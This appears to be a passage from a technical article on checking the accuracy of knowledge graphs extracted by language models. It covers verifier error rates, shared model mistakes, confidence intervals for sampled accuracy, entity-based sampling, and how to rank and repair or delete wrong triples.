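Verifiers also make mistakes. *GraphCheck* (2025), a system for checking long texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 71.1% across its benchmarks. This measure averages the share of supported claims that the system accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. On ExpertQA, one of the harder benchmarks, the system scored 60.3%, the best result of any model in the comparison. Newer models probably do better.

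Running more checks with the same model adds little. When Lin and colleagues repeated a request to one of their verifiers, it gave identical answers. They also tried asking specifically about the relation or requiring evidence before the verdict. With a fifth of the full review budget, these prompts led to two more repairs for one extractor and four fewer for the other.

### When models share mistakes

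A verifier may misread a sentence the same way the extractor did. Lin and colleagues tried to avoid this by having GPT-4.1-mini check the triples from Qwen3.5-27B, and Qwen check those from GPT-4.1. Verification worked better on GPT-4.1's triples. To find out whether the choice of verifier explained this, they had a model from a third family, Kimi K2.5, check both sets for 100 documents. The gap in AUROC between the two sets was 0.055 with Kimi and 0.041 with the original verifiers, so the gap probably comes from the triples. No model checked its own triples, so the experiment can't show how much it helps to use a different model as the verifier.

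Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, tested how well four open models, mostly from 2024, judge facts from memory. They used three sets of facts. Two were human-labeled samples of the real graphs NELL and DBpedia, and the third, FactBench, contains errors that researchers planted. The models' mistakes had limited overlap, so a second model can often catch what the first one missed.

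But all four did worse on real errors, rejecting between 43% and 78% of the false facts in NELL, compared with 77% to 94% in FactBench. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, was little better. If the models' mistakes were independent, all four would accept a false NELL fact only about 2% of the time (0.43 × 0.35 × 0.57 × 0.22). The true share is probably higher, because a plausible error about an obscure athlete is hard for any model to recognise.

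Combining the four votes helped more with NELL than with DBpedia. When Marchesin and colleagues grouped entities by the combined vote, the groups explained 35% of the variation in accuracy between entities in NELL but only 6% in DBpedia. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence for facts as varied as those in DBpedia.

### Comparing new facts with stored ones

MemGraphRAG also looks for conflicts with facts already in the graph. When the program admits a new triple, it searches for stored ones that are similar or have the same structure. If it finds any, a model reads the source passages for all of them and can delete a triple, merge duplicates or add a date. The researchers describe three kinds of conflict:

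- Two facts exclude each other, as with Newton's two birth years.
- Two facts were true at different times, as when both Trump and Biden appear as president of the United States.
- Two facts differ in detail, as when a person was born in Shanghai according to one triple and in China according to another.

Only the first is a real contradiction. Dates resolve the second, and both facts in the third are true, so deleting either one would lose information.

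In the Newton example, the model is given both passages, keeps 1643 and discards 1645. Each passage only states a year, so neither shows which is right. The model must have used something else, most likely information from its training data, which would help less with a person the data doesn't cover. The right year can also depend on the calendar. Newton was born on 25 December 1642 by the calendar then used in England, which is 4 January 1643 by the modern one. A program that allows only one birth year would have to reject a correct source that uses the other calendar.

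Without conflict handling, MemGraphRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 69.40% to 66.95%. Four other systems benefited less from MemGraphRAG's cleaner graph, gaining only 0.2 to 0.7 points on average when they used it instead of their own.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) points out that methods for checking claims against a graph often assume the graph already contains the entities involved. If a new drug is not yet in the graph, nothing there would contradict a false fact about it. If a stored fact is wrong, a program that favours stored facts will reject the correction.

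### Estimating accuracy from a sample

Checking every triple by hand is impractical for a large graph. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (2019), Gao, Li and colleagues timed people checking facts about films. Identifying an entity took about 45 seconds, and checking each fact about it took another 25. At that speed, one person would need about 287,000 hours, or 160 working years, to check all of GPTKB 2.0. Checking a random sample gives a good estimate of how many triples are wrong, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked ones are.

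In the human check of GPTKB 2.0, 189 of 200 triples were true, which is 94.5%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the result needs a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value for about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of true triples in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.945 and n = 200, this gives

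(0.9546 ± 0.0330) / 1.0192

or about 90% to 97%. For the whole graph, that means between 1.2 and 3.7 million triples that the judge would not have rated as true.

The more familiar Wald interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) gives the example of a graph that is 90% accurate and a sample in which all 30 triples are right. The Wald interval then runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% and contains the true value. In simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the Wald interval contained the true value less often than it should, especially for small samples. The Wilson interval's rate was usually within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, and its lowest was 89%,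 for a sample of 11.

The number of triples you need to sample to estimate a graph's accuracy hardly depends on the graph's size. If about 90% of triples are true, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 138 triples, whether the graph has a hundred thousand or a hundred million. A margin of 1 point takes about 3,460.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the judge accepts false triples that look plausible, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

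### Why sampling by entity is cheaper

Before judging a fact about Michael Jordan, a reviewer has to find out whether the triple refers to the basketball player or the computer scientist. After that, further facts about the same person take less time to check. In the film graph, checking 174 facts about 174 entities took 3.53 hours, while checking 178 facts about 24 entities took 1.4 hours.

To estimate a knowledge graph's accuracy, Gao and colleagues recommend selecting entities at random, in proportion to how many facts each has, and checking at most a few facts about each. The estimate is the average accuracy of the selected entities. If every entity were equally likely to be selected, those with few facts would count too much.

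This method can widen the interval, because facts about one entity are often right or wrong together. When the entities have many facts each, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is roughly

variance = (B + W/m) / n

where n is the number of entities, m is the number of facts checked for each, B is the variance in accuracy between entities and W is the variance within them. Suppose a reviewer checks 5 facts about each of 35 entities in a graph that is 90% accurate. If every entity is 90% accurate, B is 0, W is 0.09 and the margin of error is 4.4 points, the same as for 175 unrelated facts. If nine tenths of the entities are completely right and the rest completely wrong, B is 0.09, W is 0 and the margin is 9.9 points. The reviewer might as well have checked one fact per entity.

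Errors in the film graph clustered little by entity, and the margin of error was similar whether sampling by entity (4.97 points) or by single facts (4.85 points). Errors may cluster more in model-written graphs, because an invented entity or a false merge spoils many facts on one node. If they do, anyone who samples by entity but treats the facts as independent will report an interval that is too narrow. Marchesin and Silvello adapted the Wilson interval for samples drawn by entity.

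In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) used a related method to check links between names in medical abstracts and entries in medical dictionaries. They grouped identical names so that a reviewer could check them one after another. After checking 2,749 of 11,184 links, they estimated an accuracy of 91.5%, give or take 4.7 points. They calculate that this took about 29% less time than checking the same number of randomly chosen links. But by the standard formula, about 134 randomly chosen links would have given the same margin of error, so a random sample would probably have been faster.

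Models can reduce the number of facts people need to check without deciding which facts are true. Marchesin and colleagues grouped entities by how many of their facts the four models accepted, then had people check a sample from every group. The estimate used only the human labels, so bad votes could add to reviewers' work but not bias the result. For a margin of error of 5 points on NELL, people had to check an average of 54 facts, compared with 116 when sampling by entity without the votes. On DBpedia, where the votes were less informative, the number fell only from 224 to 195.

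When a graph grows, reviewers can reuse their earlier accuracy estimate and sample only the new triples. If the old part has 800,000 triples with an estimated accuracy of 95%, and a new batch of 200,000 has an estimated accuracy of 80%, the estimate for the whole graph is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Gao and colleagues found that updating estimates this way reduced the reviewing work by up to 80%.

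### Choosing which facts to review

Random sampling is the right way to measure a graph's accuracy, but it is an inefficient way to find errors. To repair a graph, reviewers should start with the triples most likely to be wrong. Lin and colleagues (November 2026) tested how much the choice of ranking matters, using the triples their models had extracted from Re-DocRED.

The reviewer was simulated and always repaired whatever was wrong according to the answer key. GPT-4.1 had produced 8,440 checkable triples, of which 5,850 were wrong. Reviewing 20% of the triples takes 1,688 reviews, and the table shows how many errors those reviews would repair under each ranking. The first row is calculated from the share of wrong triples.

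| Ranking | Qwen3.5-27B (1,739 reviews) | GPT-4.1 (1,688 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1,008 | 1,170 |
| Token probabilities | 1,417 | 1,476 |
| Stated confidence | 1,521 | 1,575 |
| Verifier alone | 1,599 | 1,678 |
| Trained classifier | 1,681 | 1,655 |
| Trained classifier plus verifier | 1,697 | 1,681 |
| Perfect ranking | 1,739 | 1,688 |

Token probabilities were the worst score, as in the earlier AUROC comparison. The verifier did better than stated confidence for both extractors, and for GPT-4.1 it also beat the classifier, which was trained on labelled documents. A developer with no labelled documents could therefore start with a verifier.

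Adding a verifier to the classifier improved AUROC but led to few additional repairs. In the main comparison, where reviewers could also correct entities, AUROC for GPT-4.1 rose from 0.879 to 0.930, but the number of repairs rose only from 1,658 to 1,685. Even perfect selection of triples would have produced only 1,688 repairs. More than two thirds of the triples were wrong and reviewers could check only a fifth of all triples, so nearly every triple that the classifier alone ranked highest was already an error. The verifier changed 1,355 decisions about what to review, but 670 of those changes helped and 643 hurt.

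Better ranking helps more when the budget is larger or errors are rarer. At a 30% budget, the verifier led to 71 more repairs for GPT-4.1. When Lin and colleagues randomly removed wrong triples until 80% of the remaining ones were right, the verifier's gain at a 10% budget rose from 9 repairs to 56. In a graph as accurate as GPTKB 2.0, finding the few errors would depend almost entirely on the ranking.

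The results for Qwen were weaker. On two further sets of 500 documents, the verifier gained 32 and 31 repairs for GPT-4.1 at a 20% budget, but only 6 and 10 for Qwen, and Qwen's gains could be due to chance. Qwen had more room for improvement on both sets, so a lack of room can't fully explain its smaller gains.

Even a gain of 27 repairs may be worth the money. The verifier used about 670 tokens per triple, or roughly 199,000 for each human review it saved. Those tokens would cost about 23 cents at the highest input price that Marchesin and colleagues list for their four models. They put the cost of an expert's judgement at $5.71 per fact, or $17.13 with three experts. That estimate seems high for simple facts, since at 70 seconds per fact it amounts to almost $300 an hour. But even at $30 an hour, the review would cost 58 cents, more than the verifier's 23. Having all four models judge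 a fact from memory cost less than a tenth of a cent.

### When correcting an entity repairs nothing

One correction to an entity can repair many triples at once, so it seems sensible to review the entities that are likely to be wrong and have many facts. A simple rule multiplies an entity's chance of being wrong by its number of facts. Lin and colleagues show why this can fail with an example of two entities that have one fact each:

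- For the first entity, there is a 60% chance that both the entity and the relation are wrong. Otherwise the triple is right.
- For the second, there is a 40% chance that only the entity is wrong. Otherwise the triple is right.

The rule gives the first entity a score of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so the reviewer starts with the first. But correcting that entity never repairs the triple, because whenever it is wrong, the relation is wrong too. Suppose the graph says that Maria Garcia the architect founded a hospital, when in fact Maria Garcia the cardiologist works there. Moving the triple to the cardiologist's node leaves a false claim that she founded the hospital. Reviewing the second entity instead would repair 0.4 triples on average.

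Joint planning estimates the chance of each combination of errors and counts a triple towards the value of reviewing an entity only if that review would repair the triple completely. A simpler plan treats the errors as independent. It multiplies the chance that the entity is wrong by the chance that the relation is right, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first entity and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the second. The first figure should be zero, but the simpler plan still correctly ranks the second entity above the first.

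The researchers compared these plans on graphs that joined entities across about 500 documents. In these graphs, 28% to 29% of the wrong triples needed more than one kind of repair. The table shows the errors that remained for one of the two further sets of documents, with a 20% budget.

| Plan | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Review triples only | 4,057 | 4,908 |
| Chance of error × number of facts | 4,251 | 5,137 |
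| Errors treated as independent | 3,987 | 4,827 |
| Joint planning | 4,005 | 4,845 |

Across both sets, the simple rule left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the original errors than joint planning did. It also did worse than never reviewing entities. The independent plan did as well as joint planning or slightly better, so a developer may not need joint planning, which is more complicated.

The gains over reviewing triples alone were small, at 0.9 to 1.8 points. On DWIE, a collection of news articles, the independent plan left 15 fewer errors for Qwen but 5 more for GPT-4.1. The labels are also uncertain. Two judge models checked a sample of cases where an extracted entity and the answer key linked to different Wikipedia entries, and they rated the key wrong in almost two thirds of them. Lin and colleagues kept the original links when they compared the plans. They also didn't model reviewers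 who introduce new errors, although the ranking of the plans stayed the same when they assumed that up to 30% of repairs would fail.

### Deleting a wrong fact or correcting it

The audit counted a wrong triple as repaired whether the reviewer replaced it with the right fact or deleted it. But replacing (Albert Einstein, born in, Munich) with (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm) lets a user find his birthplace, while only deleting the wrong triple leaves a gap that can break a chain of facts.

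Lin and colleagues counted the two separately for GPT-4.1 at a 20% budget. Their reviewer corrects a triple when the key contains the right fact and deletes it otherwise.

| | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired | 1,658 | 1,685 |
| Corrected | 345 | 288 |
| Deleted | 1,313 | 1,397 |
| Precision afterwards | 0.412 | 0.409 |

With the verifier, reviewers repaired more errors but ended up with 57 fewer true facts and slightly lower precision. The verifier probably ranked triples with no basis in the text above nearly correct ones that a reviewer could have fixed. A developer who wants a more useful graph should rank triples by how likely a reviewer is to correct them, as well as by how likely they are to be wrong.

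Some deletions also remove correct facts. The judge models estimated that 15.8% of all GPT-4.1's apparent errors were in fact supported by the source. If the same rate held for the 1,397 deleted triples, about 220 of them would be supported too. A human reviewer who read the document might keep those triples, but the simulated reviewer followed the answer key and deleted them.

Deleting whatever a model rejects, without any human review, can cost far more. Marchesin and colleagues report how often each model accepted true facts and rejected false ones, from which the effect on 1,000 facts follows:

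| Facts and model | True facts deleted | False facts deleted | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL, Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 39 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| NELL, Mistral NeMo | 255 | 70 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| DBpedia, Llama 3.1 8B | 213 | 65 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DBpedia, DeepSeek-V3 | 408 | 123 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Precision rises every time, so the filter looks successful, but the graph loses between two and four true triples for each false one it removes. Most of the triples were true to begin with, so even a modest rate of wrong rejections deletes many of them. These models judged from memory. A current model that reads the source should reject fewer true triples, but the losses can still be large in any graph that is mostly accurate. If 95% of triples are true, a verifier that catches every false one and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones would delete 47.5 true triples for every 50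 false ones.

Storing rejected triples as unasserted claims, which RDF 1.2 allows, would let a reviewer restore the true ones later.
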